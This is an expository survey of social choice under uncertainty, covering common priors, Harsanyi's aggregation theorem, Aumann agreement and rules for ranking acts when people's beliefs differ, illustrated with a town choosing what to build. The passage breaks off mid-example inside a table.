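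Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, keeps the ordinary Pareto principle and studies people with incomplete preferences who find some probability distributions more plausible than others. Society can then take everyone's preferences into account only if everyone considers the same distribution the most plausible. Even if people have similar views about the ambiguity, a slight difference in the distribution one person finds most plausible makes this impossible.

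## Requiring a common prior: what it provides and whether reason demands it

In general, society can add up people's preferences only if everyone has the same precise prior. One might accept this and suggest that rational people would all have the same precise prior. On this view, a group with no acceptable compromise includes someone who has misjudged the evidence, and both the Pareto principle and expected utility theory can stay as they are.

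### The case for a common prior

Harsanyi addressed differing priors in 1968, in work on games whose players know different things. According to *Agreeing to disagree* (Aumann 1976), he argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, used this idea as the "common prior assumption", under which people's probabilities differ only because of differences in their information, which can include experience in general.

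Requiring a common prior means treating beliefs differently from tastes. Ann and Bob can want different buildings without either being wrong. But the ground under the site is either firm or marshy. If Ann gives firm ground a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.4 on the same evidence, neither can point to a fact the other has missed.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, concludes that two Bayesians can have different priors only if they also disagree, to some extent, about how those priors arose. Suppose Ann is optimistic because of her upbringing, and Bob is pessimistic because of his. For Ann's beliefs to be consistent, she must think that her prior would have been different only if the chances had been different, but that variations in Bob's prior are unrelated to the soil. She must therefore think her upbringing was a better guide to the soil than Bob's, and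 Bob must think the reverse.

Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos (1992), in *Correlated Equilibrium with Generalized Information Structures*, found that letting players have different priors is equivalent to letting them make errors in processing information, such as taking a message at face value without considering the conditions under which they would have received it. This equivalence concerns how people play games, so it doesn't establish that everyone with an unusual prior has made an error.

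### The case against

Savage's axioms require each person's preferences to be consistent, but they don't compare one person's preferences with another's. Morris (1995) points out in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* that Savage derived utilities and probabilities in the same way, separately for each person, and asks why economists accepted personal utilities but not personal probabilities.

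A defender of a common prior can reply that beliefs, unlike tastes, concern facts. This implies that some beliefs turn out to be more accurate than others, but not that the evidence singles out one prior in advance. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason gives equal probabilities to all possibilities, so the prior it produces depends on how one lists them. Firm ground gets probability 1/2 if the list is "firm or marshy", but 1/3 if it is "firm, wet clay or peat".

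Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, doubts that the common prior assumption has a clear meaning. A model with a common prior seems to describe a stage before anyone had any information. On one reading, that stage is only a device for representing what people now believe about the world and each other. Gul argues that the prior stage is then meaningless, so the assumption cannot be interpreted. On the other reading, people actually had beliefs at that stage, and Gul calls this reading "distinctively non-Bayesian".

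In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, Bonanno and Nehring (1996) respond to this kind of objection by characterising two versions of the assumption for situations with no earlier stage. This gives the assumption a meaning, but a critic can still ask why rational people should satisfy it.

Some economists assume a common prior for a more practical reason: they think a model without one could predict anything. Hellman, in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, follows Morris in rejecting this claim. Even if it were true, it would only bear on whether the assumption makes models useful, not on whether rational people must share a prior.

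Philosophers have a related dispute over the Uniqueness Thesis, the claim that a body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude to any proposition. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* describes a moderate version limited to particular groups and subjects. Scientists with the same training, for example, might share a prior about their own field. This is more plausible than a common prior for everyone about everything, but a society that chooses between policies needs its citizens to share a prior, not only specialists within a field.

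Lederman also describes a version in which evidence supports a set of priors rather than a single one. This suits the view that evidence is often too limited to justify an exact probability, but a shared set is not enough for Harsanyi's theorem when people have maxmin preferences. To restore the theorem, reason must require precise priors or neutrality towards ambiguity, as well as agreement. In *Impartial Evaluation Under Ambiguity*, Bradley finds that even conditions weak enough to fit all the main theories of rationality require an impartial observer to be neutral towards uncertainty.

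Even if reason requires a common prior, real people don't have one. The requirement implies that Ann or Bob has made a mistake, but not which of them, and it gives a town no way to act on the preferences they actually have. Mongin and Pivato call the requirement that probabilities be identical "neither empirically plausible nor normatively warranted".

### The requirement in Jeffrey's decision theory

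Identical probabilities also emerge as a requirement in a decision theory very different from Savage's. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, people rank propositions, such as "the town builds a pool", and not acts that assign outcomes to states. If A and B can't both be true, the utility of "A or B" is

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The utility of "the town builds a pool" is therefore an average of the utilities of a pool on firm ground and a pool on marshy ground. One can divide each of these possibilities further, so the value of every proposition depends on beliefs. In Jeffrey's theory, people also keep their actual beliefs about what causes what, whereas in Savage's they must rank impossible gambles, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather.

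In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) proved that if all individuals and society have preferences that fit Bolker-Jeffrey theory, and society satisfies strong Pareto, then they must all assign the same probabilities and social utility is a sum of individual utilities. But the proof needs two strong assumptions. The first is that, for anything that matters to one person, something else is equally good or bad for that person and neutral for everyone else. Broome finds this implausible, since nearly everyone ranks nuclear war close to the bottom. The second is that everyone's utility has no upper or lower limit. Without this second assumption, the same preferences can fit several pairs of probabilities and utilities.

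For each assumption, Broome gives a counterexample in which society satisfies the other conditions but is not utilitarian. He suspects that utilitarianism may follow in other theories only because they require society to rank gambles that could never exist. *Bayesian utilitarianism and probability homogeneity* (Bradley 2005) returns to the requirement of identical probabilities in Jeffrey's framework.

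Broome has more confidence in a version of the theorem about what is good for people than in one about what they prefer. He argues that one prospect can be better for Ann than another only relative to some probabilities, and that these must be the same for everyone. The two strong assumptions are then unnecessary. Nobody has to change their beliefs under this version, but someone has to choose the probabilities, and society may have to reject options that everyone wants.

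### What a single prior provides

If people share a prior, Harsanyi's theorem extends from lotteries to acts, as Mongin's equation shows. Society uses that prior and a weighted sum of people's utilities, so it respects every unanimous preference without adopting any one person's tastes.

A shared prior also reconciles the two methods Hammond compared for judging a policy. The ex ante method adds up people's expected utilities, and the ex post method averages their total utility over the states. For example, if Ann and Bob share a prior and have equal weights, both methods give the act "pool if firm, hall if marshy" the same value.

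| | If firm | If marshy | Expected utility if both priors are 0.6 | Expected utility if Ann's prior is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Total | 1 | 1.3 | 1.12 | 1.34 |

With the shared prior, both methods give 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.3 = 1.12. With different priors, the ex ante total is 1.34, which is more than Ann and Bob's combined total in either state, so no prior for society could produce it.

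The two methods agree only if society adds utilities. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, two people agree that two states are equally likely. One act gives them utilities of 9 and 81, and the state determines who gets which. A second act does the same with 25 and 64. Each person's expected utility is 45 under the first act and 44.5 under the second, so both prefer the first. Even though they share a prior, an egalitarian who adds the square roots of their utilities prefers the second act, because the sum is 13 in either state, compared with 12 under the first.

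People with a common prior also can't all expect to gain from a bet. If Ann's expected winnings are positive, Bob's are negative by the same amount, because her winnings are his losses. But if Ann's prior that the ground is firm is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.4, they could agree that Bob pays Ann $40 if it is firm and Ann pays Bob $60 if it is marshy. Ann expects to gain 0.8 × $40 − 0.2 × $60 = $20, and Bob expects to gain 0.6 × $60 − 0.4 × $40 = $20. Even if both dislike risk, they will welcome the bet when the stakes are small enough.

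In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended this point to traders with private information. If risk-averse traders share a prior and have already made every trade that benefits them all, new private information can't make it common knowledge that they would all welcome another trade. Ann infers something about what Bob has seen from his willingness to bet, and she takes it into account. The result covers only pure speculation, so a farmer who needs rain and a builder who needs sunshine can share a prior and still insure each other.

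A common prior does not determine the weights in Harsanyi's sum or provide a way to compare a gain for Ann with a gain for Bob. Harsanyi later proposed choosing people's utility scales so that all the weights are equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that none of the theorem's assumptions justifies this.

A common prior need not be accurate either. If everyone is 95% sure that the ground is firm but it is a marsh, society will respect every unanimous preference and still build a pool that sinks. People can share a prior because they have all studied good evidence or because they have all relied on the same inaccurate newspaper.

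### One prior, different information

Harsanyi and Aumann's argument concerns the probabilities people start from, whereas the impossibility theorems concern the probabilities revealed by their present preferences, which already reflect everything they have learned. Even if reason demands a common prior, people who have learned different things will have different current beliefs, or posteriors.

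Suppose Ann and Bob both start with a probability of 0.5 for firm ground. Ann sees a soil test that is right 80% of the time and points to firm ground. Bob sees a different test that is right 60% of the time and points to marsh. Ann's probability for firm ground is now 0.8 and Bob's is 0.4. They satisfy the common prior assumption, but the impossibility theorems still apply to their current preferences.

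They can avoid this by combining their information. If the tests err independently, Ann's result multiplies the odds of firm ground by 4 and Bob's multiplies them by 2/3. The combined odds are 8 to 3, or a probability of about 0.73. But Ann wants the pool and Bob wants the library, so each has a reason to exaggerate if the town will act on their reports. Sharing information is therefore least reliable when tastes conflict.

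Alternatively, society can judge plans made before anyone sees a result, such as "build the pool if both tests point to firm ground, and otherwise the library". Everyone evaluates these plans with the original prior, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to them. This works for a town that has not yet ordered its tests. It is less convincing when "information" means a lifetime of experience, because Ann and Bob never had preferences about the town before they had any experience.

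### Agreement and deliberation

Ann and Bob may not need to show each other their test results to agree. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge in Aumann's sense if both people know it, each knows the other knows it, and so on without end.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for firm ground is a and Bob's is b. The set of states that remain possible given what is common knowledge can be divided according to what Ann would observe, and her posterior is a in each part. The probability of firm ground given the whole set is an average of these posteriors, so it is also a. By the same argument with Bob's observations, it is b. Both calculations use the same prior and the same set of states, so a and b must be equal.

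In the soil example, suppose Ann announces 0.8 and Bob announces 0.4. If each knows how reliable both tests are, each can work out the other's result, and both move to 0.73.

But equal posteriors for one event don't guarantee equal beliefs about other events. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and Ann sees only the first and Bob only the second. Whatever they see, each gives a probability of 1/2 to the event that the coins match, and this is common knowledge. Yet Ann is certain about the first coin and Bob about the second, so acts that depend on either coin can still produce the impossibility. The probability they agree on also doesn't reflect their combined information, which would tell them whether the coins match.

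Morris uses Aumann's theorem against the common prior assumption. People who seem rational often disagree in public, which the theorem seems to rule out if they share a prior. Lederman replies that the proof needs more than a common prior. It must also be common knowledge which prior people share, that they update it by the usual rule, that they know what they know, and that they learn only truths. In Lederman's examples, people meet these conditions without this being common knowledge, and they "agree to disagree". This weakens Morris's argument, but it also means we can rely less on Aumann's theorem to get from a common prior to common beliefs.

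Discussion might produce agreement where simply announcing probabilities does not. Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, treats deliberation as learning from what others report. He examines a model, developed by DeGroot and by Lehrer and Wagner, in which people repeatedly replace their probabilities with a weighted average of everyone's, giving more weight to those they respect more. Suppose Ann starts at 0.8 and gives Bob's opinion a weight of 1/4, while Bob starts at 0.4 and gives Ann's a weight of 1/2. Their probabilities move to 0.7 and 0.6, then to 0.675 and 0.65, and both eventually converge to 2/3.

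The consensus the model produces may not fit the evidence. In Bradley's example, one person has learned that A is true and gives B a probability of 0.3. The other has learned that B is true and gives A a probability of 0.3. Once they trust each other's reports, both should be certain of "A and B", but every average of their probabilities for it is 0.3. The model also does not account for where opinions come from. Two scientists who ran separate experiments provide more evidence than two who ran one experiment together, even if they report the same probabilities.

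Bradley concludes that Bayesians who learn from each other's testimony need not reach a consensus, except when they are only pooling information. If people start from different priors, even complete pooling may not produce one. Suppose Ann's odds for firm ground are 2 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 2, and they then see evidence that both consider 100 times as likely if the ground is firm as if it is not. Ann's odds become 200 to 1 and Bob's 50 to 1, so their probabilities are about 0.995 and 0.980. More evidence of this kind would bring their probabilities closer but never make them equal.

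### What a nearly shared prior provides

Under the exact theorems, priors of 0.995 and 0.980 are as much of a problem as priors of 0.8 and 0.4. But these theorems require society to respect every unanimous preference, even when nobody gains more than a trivial amount. A small difference between priors is much less of a problem if society only has to respect unanimous preferences that matter enough to everyone.

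To measure how far apart two priors are, take the event on which their probabilities differ most. That difference is their total-variation distance. Suppose each person's prior is within a distance d of society's, and each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let Ui(f) be person i's expected utility for act f under their own prior, and let Vi(f) be the expected utility of the same act, with the same tastes, under society's prior. Moving from one prior to the other shifts a total probability of at most d between states, and each shift changes utility by at most 1, so

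|Ui(f) − Vi(f)| ≤ d.

If person i expects to gain more than 2d from choosing f over g, then

Vi(f) − Vi(g) ≥ Ui(f) − Ui(g) − 2d > 0.

If this is true of everyone, any weighted sum of the Vi ranks f above g, provided no weight is negative and at least one is positive. Society can therefore use one prior and Harsanyi's sum and still respect every unanimous preference in which each person gains more than 2d. In the example with 0.995 and 0.980, a prior halfway between them gives a threshold of about 0.015. The result holds however much people's tastes differ.

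The threshold can't be any lower in general. Suppose Ann gives event E a probability of 0.5 + d, Bob gives it 0.5 − d, and society gives it 0.5. Ann and Bob each care only about winning a prize. Act f gives the prize to Ann if E occurs and to Bob otherwise, and act g does the reverse. Ann and Bob both expect to gain exactly 2d from f over g, but society is indifferent between the two acts whatever the weights. If f has even a tiny chance of wasting the prize, society prefers g.

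*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* approaches the same issue from the Pareto principle. Its approximate version of semistrong Pareto requires that if everyone finds f at least as good as g, society's utility for f is at most ε below its utility for g. A society satisfies this condition exactly when its utility function is within ε/2 of some weighted sum of individual utilities with no negative weights. If the weights add to 1, the society with a nearly shared prior is within d of such a sum, so it satisfies the condition with ε = 2d. Under further technical conditions, the distance to the nearest weighted sum is exactly half the worst violation of semistrong Pareto.

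The paper also considers a condition under which society must follow a unanimous preference only if each person's gain reaches a threshold, as in the 2d bound. Society's utility must again be close to a weighted sum, but how close depends on each person's threshold multiplied by their weight. The paper therefore favors measuring violations on society's own scale, which avoids comparing one person's threshold with another's.

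Bets also become less attractive as priors converge. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* defines a "prior distance" δ that measures how far a group is from having a common prior. For any bet, it can't be common knowledge that everyone expects to gain at least δ times the largest amount at stake. As people receive more information, δ can only shrink.

The 2d bound is less useful the more people's priors differ. If Ann's and Bob's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4 and society's is 0.6, the threshold is 0.4, which few policies will reach. Small differences can also add up when there are many states. Suppose two forecasters consider 100 possible sea levels. One gives each of the lower 50 a probability of 1.5% and each of the higher 50 a probability of 0.5%, while the other does the reverse. They differ by only one percentage point on each level, but they give the lower half total probabilities of 75%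 and 25%. If society averages their priors, the threshold is half the distance between the worst outcome and the best.

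## Keeping unanimity and asking less of society

Requiring a common prior leaves a town with no way to decide while its residents still disagree. Another approach is to allow the disagreement and respect every unanimous preference, but no longer require society's ranking to meet all the standards an individual's must meet. One could drop any of several standards, and each choice has a different drawback.

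### Why society's standards might differ

If Ann and Bob are the people a policy will affect and both prefer it, it is hard to see for whose sake the town would refuse. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, link this idea to consumer sovereignty, the principle that social decisions get their legitimacy from the preferences of the people they affect. They consider it paternalistic to set aside people's priors when judging their welfare, because forming your own beliefs about what will happen is as much a part of running your life as deciding what you want. They add that a ban on speculation would stop people from learning from it. Bubbles that arise from differing beliefs can also revive a market that had broken down because buyers feared hidden defects.

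This argument is strongest when people's beliefs determine only their own risks, and weaker when, for example, parents' beliefs about a vaccine determine their children's risks.

Society may also have good reasons to depart from expected utility. The standard example comes from the economist Peter Diamond (1967). Ann and Bob have equal claims to one indivisible good. The government can give it to Ann or toss a fair coin for it. If society finds "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it" equally good, the independence axiom implies that the coin toss is exactly as good as either, since one of them gets the good in any case. Many people still think the coin toss is better, because it gives both of them a chance.

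Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, built a theorem on this intuition. Individuals still maximise expected utility, and society still satisfies strong Pareto and continuity. Two other conditions replace independence for society. If society finds two lotteries equally good, a 70–30 mixture of them must be as good as a 30–70 mixture, and likewise for any other proportions. Independence implies this too. But if, in addition, one person prefers the first lottery and another prefers the second, a 50–50 mixture must be strictly better than either, which independence rules out. Society's ranking then has to be a quadratic function of individual expected utilities. For two people with equal claims, one such function is

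W = m(U1² + U2²) + 2U1U2,

with m between 0 and 1. Giving the good to Ann scores m, and tossing the coin scores (1 + m)/2, which is higher. If m were exactly 1, W would be the square of U1 + U2 and would rank options as Harsanyi's sum does.

Diamond's example supports the general claim that a reasonable society need not rank options as a single person would. It gives no direct reason to respect agreements that rest on different priors, because everyone agrees on the probabilities of the fair coin it uses.

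### Adding up expected utilities

The simplest proposal is to let society add up people's expected utilities, each computed with that person's own prior:

V(f) = a1U1(f) + ... + anUn(f).

With positive weights, this ranking satisfies strong Pareto and does not coincide with any one person's ranking. It is complete, has no cycles and satisfies independence, so it does not favour the coin toss in Diamond's example. It departs from the standards applied to individuals when society learns something.

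Suppose society learns that event E has occurred and compares two acts that differ only within E. The states outside E contribute the same amount to both acts and cancel. What remains of person i's term is the sum of aipi(s)ui(f(s)) over the states in E, which equals

aipi(E) × (person i's expected utility given E).

Person i's weight has therefore changed from aᵢ to aᵢpᵢ(E). If Ann and Bob started with equal weights, and Ann gave firm ground a probability of 0.6 while Bob gave it 0.4, their weights become 0.6 and 0.4 after a survey finds firm ground, or 0.4 and 0.6 after it finds marsh. In the next example, Ann wants a pool, Bob wants a library, and both value a small hall at 0.55.

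| | Pool | Library | Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Society if firm, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Society if marshy, weights 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Society with equal weights of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

As in Mongin's state-dependent solution, society ranks the pool first if the ground is firm and the library first if it is marshy, and its preferences do not determine a unique prior.

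Before the survey, Ann and Bob both prefer the plan "pool if firm, library if marshy", which each values at 0.6, to the hall. If the town returned to equal weights after the survey, it would build the hall whatever the survey found, and both would get something they had ranked below the plan. An outsider could also charge the town a small fee to replace the hall with the plan before the survey, and another to bring the hall back after it. The town avoids these problems by shifting the weights. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, lists them as general problems for any group that revises its preferences inconsistently. Such a group reverses its choices, can't carry out its plans and accepts series of bets that lose money for certain.

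The drawback is that people gain influence by having expected what happened. This is arguably fair, since Ann accepted less influence on marshy ground because she thought marsh unlikely. But the events that shift influence can be unrelated to the decision. If Ann gives each of ten independent football results a probability of 0.6, Bob gives each 0.4, and all ten occur, Ann's weight becomes about 58 times Bob's. She then has almost complete control over where the town builds its next school. If something happens that Bob considered impossible, he loses all influence.

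Andrew Critch proved the same result in 2017 for a machine that serves several principals with different priors. A Pareto-optimal policy gives more weight over time to the principals whose priors better predict what the machine observes.

Decision analysts have also derived the weighted sum without assuming the Pareto principle. They assume that each member of a group maximises subjective expected utility, but not that the group does. They treat each member's expected utility as one of the group's goals and apply utility independence, a condition from the theory of decisions with several goals. The group must then value an act at a weighted average of its members' expected utilities. Someone who doubts that unanimity should bind the group can therefore still arrive at this rule, which satisfies the Pareto principle anyway.

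The group has to choose the weights itself. According to *Foundations for group decision analysis* (2013), the weights depend on interpersonal comparisons of utility and on each member's relative importance or power. Weights that reflect power may predict what a company's board will accept, but they are a poor guide to what a government owes its citizens. The group also has to accept that events will change the weights, however it first chose them.

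### Giving up the weak sure-thing principle

When people face ambiguity, society has to give up more to add up their evaluations, because the weighted sum conflicts with the weak sure-thing principle, which even Ellsberg's choices satisfy. Proposition 4 of Gajdos and colleagues drops this principle for society but keeps it for individuals. Society's ranking must still be complete, transitive and continuous, and mixing two acts with the same regular act must not change how society ranks them. Given independent prospects, society then satisfies weak Pareto exactly when its evaluation is a weighted sum of individual evaluations, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. Nobody has to be neutral towards ambiguity, and several people can have positive weight.

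The earlier prize example shows what society loses. Ann and Bob have maxmin preferences and treat every probability of E from 0.3 to 0.7 as possible. Society gives each a weight of one half.

| | Ann | Bob | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann wins in either case | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bob wins in either case | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ann wins if E occurs, otherwise Bob | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bob wins if E occurs, otherwise Ann | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

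Society's preference about who should get the prize if E occurs depends on who would get it if E does not occur. Whether that person is Ann or Bob, society prefers, by 0.5 to 0.3, that the same person get the prize if E occurs.

A partial conditional preference ranks one prize above another given E only if the order is the same whatever happens if E does not occur. In this example it leaves the two prizes unranked. Society therefore can't work out a plan by deciding what would be best in each event and then combining the answers, which is how people usually make contingency plans.

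This society also gives up dominance reasoning, since it follows Ann and Bob in preferring the earlier lottery, which sometimes wastes the prize, to letting E decide. Gajdos and colleagues acknowledge that if individuals should respect dominance, linear aggregation here means holding society to a lower standard of rationality.

They also mention a rule that avoids weighted sums altogether. Society could value each act at the lowest individual evaluation:

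V0(f) = min over i of Vi(f).

If everyone strictly prefers one act to another, the lowest evaluation rises too, so the rule satisfies weak Pareto. It also ranks Diamond's coin toss, which scores 0.5, above giving the good to Ann, which scores 0. But mixing two equally bad outcomes then produces a better one, so society's preferences no longer satisfy independence, even for lotteries with known probabilities. Gajdos and colleagues do not know what other axioms the rule satisfies beyond completeness, transitivity and continuity.

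*Collective decisions under uncertainty* (Kurata and Nakamura 2025) gives axioms for a family of rules that includes a version of this one. Each person in the model has a single prior, and priors may differ. Society rescales each person's expected utility so that the best feasible outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0. It then computes an option's weighted sum under each weighting in a set and takes the lowest as the option's score. If Ann's weight can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 and Bob has the rest, giving Ann the good scores 0.3 and the coin toss scores 0.5. The rule is a weighted sum if the set contains only one weighting, and the minimum of the rescaled utilities if it contains every possible weighting.

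The central fairness axiom requires only that a fair coin toss between two outcomes be at least as good as one of them, where the "coin" is an event that everyone considers 50% likely.

The rescaling is more contentious. Adding an outcome to the list changes nothing unless it becomes someone's new best or worst. Suppose someone proposes an incinerator, which Ann finds as far below the library as the library is below the pool. The library moves from 0 to 0.5 on her scale, which halves her stake in the choice between the pool and the library. If Bob dislikes the incinerator no more than the pool, his stake stays the same. Proposing something Ann hates therefore reduces her influence over the choice between the other two options, even if nobody intends to build it.

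### Leaving some acts unranked

Society could also leave acts unranked when its members' disagreements give it no good reason to rank them. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that a group whose members disagree should suspend judgment about beliefs and, separately, about values. The group keeps a set of probability distributions, containing its members' priors and all averages of them, and a set of utility functions formed in the same way. It may then choose any act that has the highest expected utility under at least one pair of a distribution and a utility function.

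Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish object that this can violate the Pareto principle, as in their example of Dick and Jane. If act f's chance of the best reward rises by one percentage point, both strictly prefer it to g. But with Dick's prior and Jane's tastes, the improved f is worth 0.0735 and g 0.0935. Levi's group may therefore choose g because of a combination of beliefs and tastes that neither Dick nor Jane holds.

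Their alternative keeps each person's beliefs and tastes together. Society has a set of probability–utility pairs and prefers one act to another only if the first is better under every pair. With Dick's pair and Jane's pair in the set, society prefers the improved f, as they do. Society can follow every unanimous preference only if each pair in the set, used alone, would also lead it to follow them all. By the 1989 theorem, only Dick's and Jane's pairs meet this condition, so the set cannot include a third.

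For the same reason, it doesn't help for society to be undecided about beliefs alone. Ceron and Vergopoulos cite a result by Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon in which each member has a single prior and society has one utility function and a set of priors. If tastes and beliefs are diverse, the full Pareto principle still makes one member a dictator, because each prior in society's set, together with society's utility function, has to pass Mongin's test separately.

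If society's set contains only its members' own pairs, it gives little guidance when they disagree. Ann wants the pool and Bob wants the library, so society ranks neither above the other. The larger hall from the first town example, which Ann values at 0.6 and Bob at 0.7, is a sensible compromise. But it is not the best option under either pair, so society could not build it if it applied Levi's rule to this smaller set. Levi included averages partly to keep such compromises available. Society can permit the hall by excluding only options that everyone ranks below the same alternative, but this also permits the pool and the library.

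Gaps in a ranking also cause trouble over time. Suppose the town has a hall with a bicycle shed, which everyone likes slightly more than the same hall without one. The town ranks neither hall above or below a pool, so it may exchange the hall with the shed for the pool, and later the pool for the plain hall. Everyone is then worse off than at the start. To avoid this, the town has to remember which options it has given up.

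### Dividing the weight between two principles

All the proposals so far except Levi's require society to follow every unanimous strict preference. Ceron and Vergopoulos ask what happens if society must follow unanimity and statewise dominance only when the two agree. Their condition, weak dominance, requires society to find f at least as good as g if every member does and society finds f's result at least as good as g's in every state. Either principle on its own implies weak dominance.

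They assume that individuals maximise subjective expected utility and that society's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous and obeys independence. With some technical conditions, society must then value an act at

V0(f) = γ[α1U1(f) + ... + αnUn(f)] + (1 − γ)E0[u0(f)],

where γ is between 0 and 1 and the weights αi add up to 1. The first part adds up people's expected utilities under their own priors. The second is an expected utility computed with a prior and a utility function that belong to society. If γ is above 0, society's utility function u0 must be the sum of individual utility functions with the same weights.

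Two examples show why one might want an intermediate γ. In the first, from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, two gentlemen consider a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning. In the second, a father can pay for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for eight years of study for whichever child does better in a test. The children care only about their own years of study, and each thinks they have only a one-in-three chance of coming first.

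| | Average of people's own expected utilities | Average utility in every state |
|---|---|---|
| Duel | 0.1 | −2 |
| No duel | 0 | 0 |
| Eight years for one child | 2.67 | 4 |
| Three years for each child | 3 | 3 |

With equal weights, the Pareto principle favours allowing the duel and paying for the two short degrees, while statewise dominance favours forbidding the duel and paying for the long degree. Ceron and Vergopoulos think many people would rather forbid the duel and pay for the two short degrees. Society makes both of these choices if γ is between 3/4 and 20/21. At γ = 0.9, for example, the duel is worth −0.11 and the long degree 2.8.

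Such a society overrules a unanimous preference in the first case and ignores dominance in the second. Assuming that tastes are independent, Ceron and Vergopoulos prove that it can't fully satisfy either principle. The Pareto principle holds in full only if γ is 1, or if everyone who counts has society's prior and society's tastes are a weighted sum of theirs. Statewise dominance holds in full only if γ is 0, or if everyone who counts has the same prior. At γ = 0, society's tastes need not be related to its members' tastes. Unless people share a prior, keeping either principle in full therefore means giving up the other. Between these extremes, a higher γ makes society more inclined to follow unanimity and less to follow dominance.

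The theorem does not determine which γ to choose or where society's own prior should come from, and one number probably does not capture what people think about the two examples. If the children knew that each had an even chance of coming first, both would expect four years of study from the test and would prefer it to the two short degrees. The formula would then favour the test at every γ, provided society also weights the children equally. Someone who would still choose the two short degrees would be doing so mainly out of concern for equality between the children, rather than respect for their pessimism. Ceron and Vergopoulos suggest that their rule leaves room for fairness, but it does so only where beliefs happen to differ in the right direction.

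### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi rejected all such allowances for society. In the subtitle of *Nonlinear social welfare functions* (Harsanyi 1974), he asked whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (Harsanyi 1978), he called the Bayesian postulates "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions". Arguably, an official who takes risks with other people's lives should meet a higher standard than someone who takes risks only with their own. Harsanyi thought that anyone who finds a sum of utilities insufficiently egalitarian should give up the premise that ties social preferences to individual ones and keep the rationality axioms.

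He also had objections to Diamond's coin toss, which Epstein and Segal try to answer. One is that if tossing a coin is fairer than giving Ann the good, then tossing again should be fairer after she wins, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal reply that society should count the chance Bob has already had. Giving Ann the good after she wins keeps each person's initial chance at one half, whereas tossing again after her win would lower hers to one quarter and raise Bob's to three quarters.

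They give a similar example with one indivisible unit of health and two units of money to share between Ann and Bob. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. Society ranks plans by multiplying the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 7, for a product of 49. Once Ann has won the toss, a society that looked only at the outcomes still possible would give all the money to Bob, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. A society that still counts the half of the plan in which Bob would have won keeps to the plan, because the change would make the expected utilities 6 for Ann and 7.5 for Bob, lowering the product to 45.

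Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Epstein and Segal answer that their condition favours a coin toss only between options that society finds equally good. If nature has already given people their chances, another toss may make things worse. But their model doesn't specify when to start counting those chances, or what weights people had then, so two people could accept every axiom and still disagree about whether someone born with a serious illness has already had a fair chance of health.

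The sum of individual expected utilities has a similar defence. If society lets the weights shift, it can carry out its plans, and nobody can exploit it through a series of trades. The sum also obeys the sure-thing principle, so it needs a narrower exemption than the one Gajdos and colleagues consider under ambiguity. Harsanyi's remaining complaint would be that it violates statewise dominance. For example, it permits the duel, although it ranks a duel with a certain winner below peace, whichever gentleman wins.

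A defender can reply that this comparison uses the wrong weights. If the first gentleman wins, his weight is 0.85 and the loser's is 0.15, so the result is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, which is better than no duel. The same is true if the second wins. With weights that depend on the event, society approves of the result in every state, so the charge of inconsistency fails. But it approves only because the loser counts for less than a fifth as much as the winner, on the grounds that he did not expect to lose.

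## Judging by outcomes and the best available beliefs

Adding up people's own expected utilities preserves unanimity, but it makes how much each person counts depend on forecasts. The ex post approach instead keeps Harsanyi's standard of rationality, with one prior and one utility function for society, but no longer requires society to follow every unanimous preference between uncertain acts.

Society first ranks outcomes, following its members wherever they all agree. It then forms its own probabilities for the states from the available evidence, and ranks acts by expected utility. If it also respects unanimity about lotteries with known probabilities, Harsanyi's theorem makes its utility function a weighted sum, and it values an act at

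W(f) = Σs p0(s)[a1u1(f(s)) + ... + anun(f(s))].

This is the formula for people who share a prior, except that p0 now belongs to society and need not match anyone else's.

The ex post approach counts the preferences people would have if they knew the state, though society still decides before anyone knows it. Its supporters, of whom Peter Hammond is the best known, have no objection to following unanimous preferences about a roulette bet, where everyone uses the same probabilities.

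### Agreement for opposite reasons

The case for overruling a unanimous preference starts from examples like one by Mongin and Pivato. Ann and Bob can accept act g or stay with g′, which gives each of them 0 in either state.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Bob's probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
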